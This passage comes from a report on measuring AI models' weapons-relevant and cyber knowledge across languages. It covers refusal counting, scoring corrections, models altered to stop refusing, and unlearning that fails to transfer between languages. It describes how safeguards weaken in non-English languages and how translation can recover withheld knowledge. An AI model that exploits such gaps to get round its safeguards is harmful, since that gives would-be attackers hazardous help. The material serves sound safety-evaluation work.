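At these rates, refusals hardly affect the result. They amount to about eight biology questions and seven chemistry questions. Even if gpt-oss-120b had answered all of them correctly, its scores would have risen by at most 0.6 and 1.7 points, which is less than the margins of error Meta gives for them (1.9 and 4.3 points).

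No published study appears to report how often models refuse WMDP questions in translation. The nearest evidence is from *HealMed* (2026), which measured how often four commercial models refused harmless, open-ended medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused none of the English questions, 1.5% of the Swahili ones and 2.0% of the Zulu ones. It gave 3,600 answers, so if the languages had equal shares, it refused about six questions in Swahili and eight in Zulu. The other three models refused almost nothing. These rates are low, but they show that a model that refuses nothing in English may still refuse questions in other languages. Some of the refusals may have been language deflections, because the study counted as a refusal any answer that explicitly declined and offered nothing of substance.

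*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) found no clear change in four models' refusals when parts of 50 harmless prompts were translated into Chinese or Spanish. The estimated changes ranged from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 6, none distinguishable from zero. With only 50 prompts, the test could easily have missed a change of a few points.

Neither study used questions about weapons, and refusal may change more on those. Evaluators have little to test this with, since public translations of WMDP or the main virology tests seem to be very rare, if any exist. The Apertus developers' tests show that some material exists, but one developer's tests are not a common benchmark.

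A translated test would still miss the non-English technical knowledge that the Frontier Model Forum warns about. To detect it, experts would have to write new questions in languages such as Russian or Chinese, and such tests seem to be at least as scarce as translated ones.

### Allowing for the refused questions

If refusals become common when questions are translated, an evaluator has to decide how to count them. Suppose a model is given the same 400 four-option questions in two languages (the numbers are invented). In English it gets 300 right and 80 wrong, and refuses 20. In the other language it gets 200 right and 120 wrong, and refuses 80.

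If refusals count as wrong answers, the model scores 300/400 = 75% in English and 200/400 = 50% in the other language. The 25-point gap combines differences in knowledge and in refusal. Leaving out the refused questions (20 in English and 80 in the other language) gives 300/380 = 78.9% and 200/320 = 62.5%, a gap of 16.4 points. But this method assumes that the refused questions are no harder than the others. That is doubtful, because a model probably refuses the most hazardous questions, which may also be the most specialised.

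The evaluator can avoid the assumption by calculating the lowest and highest scores the model could have achieved without refusing. If it got R questions right and refused F of N, then:

R / N ≤ score without refusals ≤ (R + F) / N

The lower limit counts every refused question as wrong, and the upper limit counts every one as right. In the example, the English score lies between 75% and 80% and the other score between 50% and 70%. The model would therefore do worse in the second language however it answered the refused questions, by at least 5 points (75 − 70) and at most 30 (80 − 50).

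The range for the gap is 25 points wide, the sum of the two refusal rates (5% and 20%). At gpt-oss-120b's refusal rate on English biology questions, the range for a single score would be 0.6 points wide. These ranges account only for refusals, so the evaluator must also allow for chance in the choice of questions, which adds a margin of roughly five points to a score of 50% on 400 questions.

Guessing also distorts the comparison. Suppose the model knows the answer to a share K of the questions and guesses evenly among the options on the rest. Its accuracy A is then:

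A = K + (1 − K) / 4

Solving for K gives the correction for guessing:

K = (A − 0.25) / 0.75

Among the questions the model answered, correcting for guessing lowers the English score from 78.9% to 71.9% and the score in the other language from 62.5% to 50.0%. The gap grows from 16.4 to 21.9 points because guessing adds more points to the lower score.

| Way of scoring | English | Other language | Gap (points) |
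|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals counted as wrong | 75.0% | 50.0% | 25.0 |
| Answered questions only | 78.9% | 62.5% | 16.4 |
| Limits for refused questions | 75.0–80.0% | 50.0–70.0% | 5.0–30.0 |
| Answered questions, corrected for guessing | 71.9% | 50.0% | 21.9 |

The evaluator can also combine the correction with the limits. The correction implies that the model knew the answers to about 273 of the questions it attempted in English and 160 of those it attempted in the other language. Depending on whether it knew none, some or all of the answers to the questions it refused, it knew 68.3% to 73.3% of the answers on the English test and 40% to 60% on the other. The gap in knowledge is between 8.3 and 33.3 percentage points.

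The correction assumes that a model that doesn't know an answer guesses at random among all the options. A model that can rule out two of four options will guess right half the time, so the formula will give it credit for some answers it does not know. A model with a firm misconception may do worse than chance. Models may also favour a particular letter when they are unsure, and this bias could differ between languages. Shuffling the options and repeating the test reduces the bias's effect on the score.

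To narrow the range, the evaluator has to find out how the model would have answered the questions it refused. In the example, this means retesting only those 100 questions, 20 in English and 80 in the other language, with a different probe.

### Reading the answer from the model's probabilities

A language model produces text by giving a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. An evaluator with access to these probabilities can present a multiple-choice question and take the most probable of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the model's answer. The model can't refuse, because it doesn't write a reply.

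Refusal training can still affect the numbers. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.90 to a word that would begin an apology, and 0.06, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 to the four letters. The evaluator records "A". Rescaled so that the four letters add up to 1, its probability is:

0.06 / (0.06 + 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.60

A model can appear fairly confident in one answer letter even when all four letters together have only a tenth of the probability. The order of such small values may reflect knowledge or a bias toward "A". Evaluators should therefore report the total probability of the four letters in each language. If the total is 0.95 in English and 0.10 in Swahili, the two scores do not mean the same thing, even though neither test recorded a refusal.

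Some evaluators instead calculate the probability of each option's full text. This avoids relying on answer letters, but longer options tend to score lower because each additional token tends to reduce the total. Models often split words in low-resource languages into more tokens than English words, so the effect can differ by language. Dividing by the number of tokens roughly corrects for length.

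Many commercial services give users few of these probabilities or none, which limits where the method can be used. The method also suits older models better than current ones, which often reason at length before they answer. Meta ran gpt-oss-120b at its highest reasoning setting and allowed each model up to 65,536 tokens of output. Probabilities measured before the first token leave out all of that reasoning and may greatly underestimate what the model can do on a hard question.

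### Models without refusal training

A helpful-only model is a version that its developer has not trained to refuse requests and uses for internal testing. Evaluators can ask it open-ended questions and see the whole answer. Bowen and colleagues recommend testing with and without safeguards, which evaluators can do by comparing the helpful-only model with the released one. If the helpful-only model does equally well in English and Korean but the released model complies more often in Korean, a weaker safeguard in Korean is the likely cause.

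Outsiders rarely have access to a helpful-only model, but for open models they can use variants that someone has altered after release to stop refusals. Developers and modifiers may have checked both kinds of model mainly in English, so a model that doesn't refuse in English may still refuse in other languages. The alteration may also have damaged the model's ability in those languages.

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) provide evidence for this concern in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. They gave ordinary and altered versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 model 1,400 harmful requests in each of twelve European languages. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers in six of those languages, with model sizes in billions of parameters.

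| Language | Ordinary, 8B (%) | Altered, 8B (%) | Altered, 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6 | 74.7 | 81.1 |
| Spanish | 2.9 | 73.5 | 76.2 |
| German | 0.7 | 26.2 | 49.8 |
| Polish | 2.3 | 79.0 | 88.9 |
| Lithuanian | 15.4 | 41.9 | 50.4 |
| Latvian | 34.6 | 53.9 | 57.3 |

If the alteration had removed refusal equally in every language and done no damage, the rates in the two altered columns would probably vary much less between languages. German has the lowest rate of all twelve languages in both altered models. There is far more German text on the web than Lithuanian or Latvian, so weak German is unlikely to be the main explanation. The altered models may still have refused many German requests.

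Other explanations are possible. Krasnodębska and colleagues generated the requests separately in each language, so the German ones may have differed from the English ones. They also relied on automated classifiers, which may have missed more of the harmful answers in German. They used the altered models as the starting point for a safety training experiment and did not investigate why the rates differed.

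An evaluator can answer the objection by checking the altered model in every language of the test. One check is to count the remaining refusals. If 20% of German answers are still refusals, the evaluator can apply the same limits as in the worked example. The other check is to give the original and altered models a harmless test in each language. If the altered model does much worse than the original in Lithuanian but not in English, the alteration has probably damaged its Lithuanian. Global MMLU, a general-knowledge test, would suit this purpose. Krasnodębska and colleagues used it to see whether their safety training had reduced ability, and it covers nine of their twelve languages.

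A helpful-only model from the developer avoids damage from later alteration, but it may differ from the released model in other ways. If the developer used mainly English examples to train it to follow instructions, it may answer worse in Lao than the released model does.

### Harmless tasks that need the same skill

Evaluators can also test the same skill on a less dangerous subject. For its biology tests, Meta worked with outside experts to identify laboratory work relevant to a biological attack. The experts then matched the dangerous organisms and toxins with "proxy agents", which have similar properties but less potential for harm. From this work they wrote 200 questions with one correct answer each and 100 with several. Another test had 400 questions based on detailed procedures for 15 low-risk organisms.

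Asking about a less dangerous subject doesn't always prevent refusals. The model gpt-oss-120b refused 3.75% of the single-answer questions about proxy agents and 3.29% of the others, more than it refused on WMDP. It refused no questions on three outside tests of virology, human pathogens and molecular biology. The wording of a question may affect refusal as much as the danger of its subject, so evaluators need to count refusals on harmless tasks too.

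The method assumes that skill at the substitute task implies skill at the dangerous one. Experts have to judge whether this holds for each task in each language, since a language may have much more text on one task's subject than on the other's.

An evaluator who uses only easy harmless questions might wrongly conclude that a model is equally capable in two languages. *MDK12-Bench* (2025) translated school exam questions from English into Chinese and gave both versions to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads text and images. Translation barely changed its accuracy on easy and medium questions but lowered it significantly on hard ones. The result covers one small model, and hard questions may also be harder to translate.

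Harmless tasks also help answer a common objection to WMDP, that recognising the right option is not the same as being able to help an attacker. *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, explains that laboratory work depends on interpreting ambiguous results and deciding what to do next, and that colleagues share much of the knowledge this requires without it ever reaching textbooks. SecureBio developed the Virology Capabilities Test with the Center for AI Safety to measure this kind of troubleshooting. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in 2025.

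Scores on these tests support the objection. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) compared two Amazon models that both scored about 0.82 on the WMDP biology questions. On the virology test, Nova 2.0 Lite scored 0.29 and the older Nova 1.0 Pro scored 0.15. On BioLP-Bench, which asks models to find errors in laboratory procedures, they scored 0.24 and 0.11. In Meta's results, Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b also scored almost the same on WMDP biology, at 86.4% and 86.3%, but scored 27.3% and 40.7% on the text-only virology questions.

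Models with the same WMDP score can therefore differ a good deal in practical skill, and the same may be true of one model in two languages. A model that scores 82% in both English and Hindi may still be much worse at solving a laboratory problem in Hindi. Scores on different tests are not on a common scale, however. Nova 2.0 Lite's 0.29 in virology is above the human experts' average, even though it is far below the model's 0.82 on WMDP.

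WMDP is still useful as a first screen, because a model that lacks the basic knowledge is unlikely to give practical help. For models that pass it, evaluators need tests of practical skill or trials with people. Krishna and colleagues describe one such trial, in which nearly 800 participants took part in attack-planning exercises. The model stayed below Amazon's threshold for CBRN weapons overall, but it improved the scientific and technical parts of radiological attack plans. Evaluators could not have learned this from WMDP, which has no radiological questions. Repeating a trial of that size in several languages would be expensive.

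### Cyber tasks that a computer can mark

In cybersecurity, a computer can often check whether the model succeeded. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model works in an isolated computer system and has to find a hidden piece of text called the flag. The scoring program only compares the model's submission with the flag, without judging grammar or style, so it works equally well in every language. Cybench, a common test of this kind, has 40 challenges from past professional competitions.

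The scoring program shows whether a model found the flag, but not why it failed. In Meta's tests, gpt-oss-120b sometimes gave general advice on how to solve a challenge without taking the steps itself. Meta calls these responses possible "soft refusals" and suggests they may have contributed to the model's score of 0% on the hard challenges. A soft refusal and a lack of skill produce the same score, so evaluators have to read the record of each failed attempt to tell them apart.

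Translation also changes less of a cyber task than of a written question. The evaluator translates the instructions but usually leaves the code, commands and error messages as they were, so once the model has understood the task, it may do the rest much as it would in English. A Korean score similar to the English one would therefore show that the model can follow instructions in Korean, but not that it can explain an attack to a Korean speaker.

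Government institutes tried this comparison in February 2025, in a joint exercise described in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The United Kingdom led the cyber strand, in which the institutes tested Mistral Large, an openly downloadable model, on Cybench and an internal French benchmark. Japan and South Korea translated the tests to find out whether the model's skill changed when the instructions were not in English. The model had ten attempts at each task and up to 100 messages per attempt.

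The design was promising, but the published account gives no cyber scores by language and is unclear about which languages the Cybench runs covered. According to the main text, Japan used Cybench data to compare Japanese with English, but a footnote lists 800 attempts in English and Korean (40 tasks × 2 languages × 10 attempts). The longer report on the exercise, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, is about safeguards and has no cyber chapter. The exercise shows that institutes can run such a test together, but provides no public evidence on whether cyber skill falls in Japanese or Korean.

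Even with published scores, 40 tasks would be too few for a precise answer. The four models in Meta's report solved between 7 and 11 of the Cybench challenges with ten attempts at each, so a difference between two languages would probably amount to only a few tasks.

The way evaluators combine the attempts can hide a difference too. Meta counted a task as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeded, a measure called pass@10. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, then:

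pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)^10

A model with a 50% chance of succeeding on each attempt has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (its pass@10). If its chance per attempt falls to 25% in another language, its pass@10 is still 94.4%, so halving the success rate lowers pass@10 by only 5.5 percentage points. Pass@10 is a sensible measure of what a patient attacker could achieve, but evaluators comparing languages should also report the success rate per attempt.

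If a model attempts each task only once per language, it could easily solve a task in English and fail it in Korean by chance. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a later joint exercise that tested two unnamed models on Cybench and on an easier set of challenges, InterCode. On InterCode, one model solved 49% of the tasks in some attempts but not in others, and the other model did so on 57%.

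Seah and colleagues also found several causes of failure largely unrelated to knowledge. One model used up its text allowance on about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, though doubling the allowance barely helped. The other usually stopped long before the limit. Both sometimes called tools incorrectly or confused file locations. Any of these problems could be more common when the instructions are in another language, and an evaluator might then mistake them for weaker cyber skill.

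The later exercise did not test for this. Its cyber strand varied the models' text allowance, tools, prompts and output randomness, but not the language. The institutes did translate tasks into eight languages for the other strand, which tested whether models would assist with fraud or leak private information.

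## Asking the same question in several languages

An evaluator who gives a model the same test in English and Korean usually reports two average scores. The evaluator also has a pair of answers to each question, and the pairs contain information that the averages lose. If a model reliably answers a question in English, the knowledge is in the model. When it misses the Korean version, it may have misread the question, failed to retrieve the fact or failed to express the answer, but it does not lack the fact. (A refusal or a bad translation could also cause the miss, so evaluators have to count refusals separately and check the translations.)

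### What two averages leave out

Suppose a model answers the same 400 four-option questions in English and in another language, and refuses none of them. The table sorts the questions by result. Its numbers are invented.

| | Right in the other language | Wrong in the other language | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in English | 210 | 90 | 300 |
| Wrong in English | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 220 | 180 | 400 |

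The model scores 75% in English and 55% in the other language. It could have answered anywhere from 80 to 180 questions correctly only in English, judging by those averages alone. If the number were 180, it would also have answered 100 questions correctly only in the other language, as though it had learned different facts in each. The paired table rules that out, because it shows that the model answered 220 questions correctly in the other language and got 210 of those right in English too. The model seems to have a single body of knowledge, part of which it can't use in the other language.

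Pairing also makes the comparison more precise, because a hard question tends to lower both scores. If b questions are right only in English, c are right only in the other language and n is the total, the standard error of the gap is:

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(90 + 10 − 80² / 400) / 400 ≈ 0.023

The 20-point gap therefore has a margin of error of about 4.5 points. With a separate set of 400 questions for each language, the margin would be about 6.5 points.

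Some of the 90 English-only correct answers will be lucky guesses. On questions the model knows in neither language, a lucky answer should be about as likely in one language as in the other. The model answered only 10 questions correctly in the other language alone, so luck probably explains about 10 of the 90. To check this, the evaluator can ask each English question several times, reordering the options each time, and keep only the questions the model nearly always gets right.

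### Consistency and accuracy

Cross-lingual consistency is how often a model gives the same answer to the same question in different languages. It differs from accuracy, because a model that gives the same wrong answer in both languages is consistent. In the example, the model gave the same answer on the 210 questions it got right in both languages and different answers on the 100 it got right in only one. The table does not show whether it chose the same wrong option on the 90 it got wrong in both, so its consistency could be anywhere from 52.5% to 75%.

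The model probably has the same misconceptions in both languages on many of the questions it missed in both. If it guessed independently in each language whenever it didn't know the answer, 90 double misses would come with about 30 questions answered correctly by luck in each language alone, but only 10 were answered correctly in just the other language.

One older measure of consistency counts only correct answers. It divides the number of questions the model answers correctly in both languages by the number it answers correctly in at least one, which gives 210/310, or 68%, in the example. A low value can mean that the languages share little knowledge or only that the model is weak in one of them. *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Fernández and Bisazza, 2023) proposed RankC to separate consistency from accuracy. RankC compares how the model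 ranks all the candidate answers, right or wrong, in the two languages.

For a question with N candidates, the evaluator sorts them by the model's probabilities in each language. P@j is the share of the top j candidates that the two lists have in common:

P@j = (number of candidates in the top j of both lists) / j

The consistency of one question is a weighted average of these shares:

consistency = w₁ × P@1 + w₂ × P@2 + … + w_N × P@N

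w_j = e^(N − j) / (e^(N − 1) + e^(N − 2) + … + e^0)

RankC is the average over all questions. Each weight is about 2.7 times the next one, so agreement on the top answer counts most. In an example from Qi and colleagues, a model has to name the original language of *The Godfather*. It ranks the candidates Italian, English, Russian when asked in English, and Italian, Russian, English when asked in Spanish. The top answers match, so P@1 is 1. The top two have one candidate in common, so P@2 is 1/2, and P@3 is always 1 with three candidates. The result is 0.67 × 1 + 0.24 × 1/2 + 0.09 × 1 = 0.88, which is high even though the model's top answer is wrong in both languages.

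A RankC score is hard to interpret without knowing the number of candidate answers, because two unrelated rankings would average about 16% with ten candidates and about 38% with four. Qi and colleagues tested three small models from before 2023 in 17 languages, with about ten candidates per question. The models averaged between 25% and 32%, well below the 63% or more that a model would get by giving the same top answer to each question in every language. Within one model family, a fivefold increase in size raised accuracy but added only about 2 points of consistency.

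*A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) still uses this measure, but it requires the model's probabilities, which many commercial services withhold. For hazard testing, the paired table is usually more useful, because a model that gives the same wrong answers about virology in every language is little help to an attacker.

### How much knowledge crosses languages

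A model may have learned the facts in an ordinary test separately in several languages. Researchers can avoid this by testing it on facts it was trained on in only one language. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) taught a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, facts about fictional authors. After training in English, the model scored 93 on questions in English but only 10 to 15 in Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. When trained in any of the other four languages instead, it scored at least 82 in that language and at most 16 in the rest. These results are probably close to a worst case for transfer between languages, because facts from a short round of extra training may spread less well than facts repeated many times in the original training.

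For real facts, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025), in *ECLEKTIC*, wrote 384 questions from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of twelve languages, and translated each question into the other eleven. They defined a transfer score:

transfer = questions right in both languages / questions right in the source language

With English as the source language, the invented example has a transfer score of 210/300, or 70%. The best models that Goldman and colleagues tested, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro, scored 67% and 65%, and four small open models scored between 17% and 40%. Larger versions of Qwen 2.5 knew more facts, but the share they carried over to other languages grew only slightly above about 14 billion parameters.

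Facts transferred much more easily between languages with the same script. Gemini 2.0 Pro carried over every fact from German to Indonesian but only 23.5% from Portuguese to Japanese. Newer models still have this problem. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026) reports accuracy 13% lower when the two languages do not share a script.

The largest paired comparison, *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), covers 91 languages. Its four-option questions come mostly from local school, university and professional exams, and GPT-5.5 translated them into English. The paper separates questions whose answers are the same everywhere, such as those on physics and biochemistry, from questions about local matters documented mainly in local sources. The table gives average accuracy for six of the 23 models.

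| Model | General, original language (%) | General, English (%) | Local, original language (%) | Local, English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1 | 75.5 | 75.2 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7 | 76.0 | 72.5 | 63.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0 | 76.0 | 67.0 | 60.8 |
| Gemma 4-31B | 70.9 | 72.1 | 57.0 | 51.0 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 64.3 | 71.6 | 43.1 | 45.1 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 37.5 | 53.8 | 29.5 | 35.4 |

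The general questions are the closest to weapons-related science. On these, the three commercial models in the table did slightly better in the original language than in English, while Llama 3.1-8B scored 16 points lower outside English. A large drop on a translated science test is therefore normal for a small open model but would be surprising for a commercial one, where the evaluator should suspect the translation or the safeguard before assuming a lack of knowledge.

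These figures are averages over many languages, so they can hide a severe weakness in a few. Machine translation may also have spoiled some of the English versions. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), which put the same questions to 30 models in six languages, found noticeable variation even in several models with more than 20 billion parameters.

### Knowledge gaps and unstable answers

A model can also miss a question because its answers vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose that in Korean it chooses the right option 40% of the time and each of the three wrong options 20% of the time. A single attempt will be wrong 60% of the time, but over 50 attempts the right option should come up about 20 times and each wrong one about 10 times, so the most common answer will usually be correct.

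Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, argue that most cross-lingual gaps are of this kind. In one example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash what year an Indian organisation was founded, and it answered correctly in Hindi. Its answers in other languages were scattered around the correct year, whereas they should have been arbitrary if the model had no access to the fact in those languages.

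To test the idea more widely, Piratla and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each question ten times in each language. As they combined more attempts, the answers in different languages moved closer together. They estimate that, for 90% to 95% of the questions, the model favoured the same answer in both languages but with less confidence in one. They caution that this may not hold for languages that are very rare in a model's training data.

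If a model answers a question correctly once in English and incorrectly once in Korean, it may still be able to retrieve the fact in Korean, only a little less reliably. Repeating the question is especially important in weakly supported languages, where *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) finds significantly more variation between runs.

### Follow-up tests for the missed questions

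Once evaluators know which questions a model answers correctly only in English, they can change one part of each question at a time and see which changes restore the right answer. The table shows what each successful change would suggest about a question the model missed in Korean.

| Change | What a recovery suggests |
|---|---|
| Ask several times and take the most common answer | The model's answers in Korean are unstable |
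| Have the model translate the question into English, then answer | The model can read the question but retrieves the fact better through English |
| Put the question in English and keep the options in Korean | The model had trouble reading the Korean question or retrieving the fact from it |
| Put the options in English and keep the question in Korean | The model had trouble with the Korean options |
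| Put only the names in English | The model did not recognise a name |
| Supply a passage that contains the answer | The model can read and answer in Korean but did not retrieve the fact |

Goldman and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash with and without a supplied passage. Without one, the model answered 34.5% of the questions correctly in both languages. With the relevant passage in the source language, the figure rose to 94.3%. The model could evidently read the questions and express the answers, so its main difficulty was retrieval. Names seem to cause much of this difficulty. Piratla and colleagues replaced the names in translated questions with their original forms, which recovered 60% to 70% of the accuracy that Gemini 2.0 models had lost.

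Questions with answer options in another language need a control, since models rarely see such mixtures and may make errors because of the mixing itself. An evaluator can mix the languages in the same way for questions that the model answers correctly in both languages. If the model then gets many of them wrong, the mixed format is causing errors. Piratla and colleagues tested mixed versions of questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, in five languages. Over ten attempts per question, the models' most frequent answers matched those for the unmixed versions about 95% of the time, so most of the errors seem to have come from variation between attempts.

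Self-translation, in which the model translates the question before answering it, is easy to run on any model. In the invented example, the evaluator asks the 90 English-only questions again in the other language and tells the model to translate them into English first. The model now gets 60 right, compared with about 22 expected from guessing among four options. Correcting for guessing implies that it answered about 50 from knowledge, so it had trouble retrieving those facts when asked directly in the other language. It already knew the answers to most of the remaining 40 in English, so either its own translation or the test's translation probably lost the meaning. The evaluator can read the model's translations to find out which.

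Comparing self-translation with guessing overstates its benefit, because the model might have answered some questions correctly on a second attempt without translating them. The evaluator should also ask the 90 questions again without translation. If the model then answered 35 correctly, translation would account for only 25 of the 60 recovered with self-translation. The evaluator should also try self-translation on the 210 questions that the model had answered correctly in both languages, since a bad translation can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

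Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, ran a similar control on six models. They gave every instruction in the language of the question and used two sets of facts, one from Goldman and colleagues and one limited to facts documented in all the languages tested. Translating into English before answering raised accuracy by 9 points on the first set and 12 on the second. Part of this gain came from the extra reasoning alone, since reasoning in the original language added 6 and 7 points. When the model first considered where the fact came from and then chose which language to use, the gains were 15 and 16 points. English is therefore not always the best language for recalling a fact, and a model that fails after translating into English may still have the knowledge.

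Self-translation does not help every model. Piratla and colleagues found that it raised the share of questions answered correctly in both languages from 23.7% to 36.2% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 51.3% to 54.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, the share rose or fell by less than 2 percentage points. So if a model still answers incorrectly after self-translation, that is weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

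Translating a hazardous question into English may also change whether the model refuses it, so the evaluator has to count refusals again in every follow-up test.

### The language of the answer

A multiple-choice question requires only a letter, so it hardly tests whether a model can express an answer in another language. To test this, the evaluator can ask the question in English and require the answer in the other language. If the model answers correctly in English but gives a wrong or garbled answer in Korean, the problem is with expression.

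The best evidence on this comes from harmless office tasks. In *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) wrote 90 short tasks, such as finding the final time of a meeting after several changes. The instruction, the source text and the required response could each be in English, Spanish or Chinese, and they ran all 27 combinations on 20 models. An answer succeeded only if it had the right meaning, used the required language and followed the requested format. Nawal and colleagues later varied similar roles one at a time with harmful requests.

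| Part of the task | Success in English (%) | Success in Spanish (%) | Success in Chinese (%) | Range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 74.4 | 75.5 | 73.7 | 1.8 |
| Source text | 72.9 | 75.8 | 75.0 | 2.9 |
| Response | 81.9 | 71.1 | 70.6 | 11.3 |

The response language mattered far more than the other two. Part of the difference came from strict language rules, under which a Chinese answer failed if it contained a single English word such as "Room". But the meaning was also correct less often in Spanish responses (88.5%) and Chinese ones (85.1%) than in English ones (94.2%). The effect was weaker for tasks that needed only a short value, such as a time or a place. On these tasks, Chinese responses succeeded about as often as English ones (74.6% against 74.3%), and Spanish ones succeeded about 70% of the time.

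All three languages are well supported, and the tasks test how well a model handles a supplied text more than they test its knowledge. Still, the results suggest that hazard tests with long written answers will show larger differences between languages than multiple-choice tests do, even when the model's knowledge is the same. An evaluator who finds such a difference should ask for the answers in English before attributing the difference to weaker knowledge.

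### Knowledge that an English test cannot find

The model answered 10 questions only in the other language. That count is a poor estimate of how much information it can give only in that language, because a test translated from English misses most of what is written only in other languages.

The results of Romanou and colleagues suggest that this knowledge can be substantial. On the local questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 75.2% in the original language and 63.3% in English, so it answered at least 11.9% of them correctly only in the original language. These questions cover subjects such as traditional instruments and local history, but the same could be true of technical literature that exists mainly in Russian or Chinese.

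### Whether unreachable knowledge counts as capability

If a model knows a hazardous fact in English but can't produce it in Korean, evaluators may disagree about whether to call it capable in Korean. One reason not to is that a test should measure what users can get. A Korean speaker who asks directly gets a wrong answer and may have no way of knowing it is wrong. On this view, counting the English knowledge overstates how much the model helps in Korean.

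The objection is that users can get past the barrier very easily, by putting the question through a translation tool or telling the model in Korean to translate it first. Diskind and colleagues obtained their gains from instructions of this kind, without retraining the models or giving them outside information. A model's knowledge in its best language is therefore the more relevant measure when deciding whether to release it. A weak score in Korean should not lower the estimate of what a determined attacker could learn.

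This argument applies only to knowledge that a user can recover without already knowing the answer. Diskind and colleagues also calculated how often at least one of several attempts in different languages was correct, but warn that luck inflates this figure. On a multiple-choice question with four options, 13 random guesses would include the right answer about 98% of the time. An attacker who gets 13 conflicting answers can't tell which to trust, so evaluators should count the answer that a user would choose, such as the most common one.

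A model may hold knowledge that does not appear in its answers. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) examines how much this explains differences between languages, using eight open models that judged 1,500 claims in eight languages. The models, especially the two smallest, distinguished true claims from false ones better in English. If recovering the unexpressed knowledge requires access to a model's internal workings, it matters little for a model that people can use only through a company's interface. It matters more for a model that anyone can download, because a user could train it to express in Korean what it already knows.

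## When the safeguard is the removal of knowledge

A refusal stops a model from answering, whereas missing knowledge makes its answers wrong. Unlearning blurs this distinction because it is a safeguard that works by removing knowledge. If a developer makes a model unlearn virology facts, success means a lower score on a virology test, which a lack of capability would also produce.

Suppose a developer has tried to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and the model fails a test of that knowledge in English but passes it in Korean. The model refuses nothing in either language, so an evaluator who counts refusals will find no difference in safeguards and may conclude that the model knows more in Korean. More likely, the removal worked in English but did not carry over to Korean. Some removal methods make this mistake easier to make. Xiang and colleagues, for example, trained their models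 to prefer answers such as "I don't know", which look like real ignorance.

### How unlearning is trained and tested

The developer starts with a forget set, which holds the material to remove, and a retain set, which holds similar material the model should keep. The simplest methods continue training the model to lower this quantity:

objective = average error on the retain set − average error on the forget set

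The minus sign means training rewards the model for getting the forget set wrong. Other methods penalise correct answers more gently, or disrupt the model's internal representation of the forget set while keeping its other representations stable.

The ideal result is a model that behaves as if it had never seen the forget set. Checking this directly in a large model would mean retraining it from scratch without that material, which is rarely practical. Researchers therefore teach a small model invented facts and then remove some of them. Most use TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors. They also train a reference model on only the retain set, to see how a model that never learned the forgotten facts behaves.

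With these models, a researcher can calculate how much access to a fact remains:

share left = (after − never taught) / (before − never taught)

Each term is the probability a model assigns to the correct answer. If that probability is 0.80 before unlearning, 0.24 after it and 0.10 in the model that never learned the facts, the share left is 0.14/0.70, or 20%.

### False facts learned from other languages

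*Learn and Unlearn in Multilingual LLMs Safety* (Lu and Koehn, 2024) was an early warning about unlearning only in English. Lu and Koehn trained nine versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, each on real English news mixed with false claims in one of nine languages, and then tried to remove the claims.

When the false claims came from English text, unlearning in English removed 94% of the false answers, whatever language the question was in. When the claims came from text in another language, unlearning in English removed 90% of the false answers to English questions. It removed only about 55% of the false answers to questions in the language of the false text, even with further training, so a test only in English would have made the unlearning look successful.

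Unlearning in the original language instead removed 97% of the false answers in that language, but false answers to English questions rose by 11%. Only unlearning in a mixture of English and the original language removed nearly all the false answers in every language. This is hard to do with hazardous knowledge, because a developer may not know which languages a model learned it from.

When Lu and Koehn added languages indiscriminately, applying unlearning in 20 that included neither English nor the language of the false text, false answers rose by 30% in English and by 117% in low-resource languages outside the 20.

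Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, found the opposite. They translated TOFU into four languages and also wrote the Hindi and Chinese versions in Latin letters. Compared with unlearning in a single language, unlearning in every language but one improved forgetting in the language left out. The two teams used different facts, models and methods, so it is unclear which difference explains the disagreement.

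Most of the unlearning methods that Lizzo and Heck tried did not remove facts in languages other than the one used for unlearning. The exception was their own method, which finds the part of the model's parameters that encodes the unwanted facts and subtracts it. Removal also tended to transfer better from English to other languages than the other way round.

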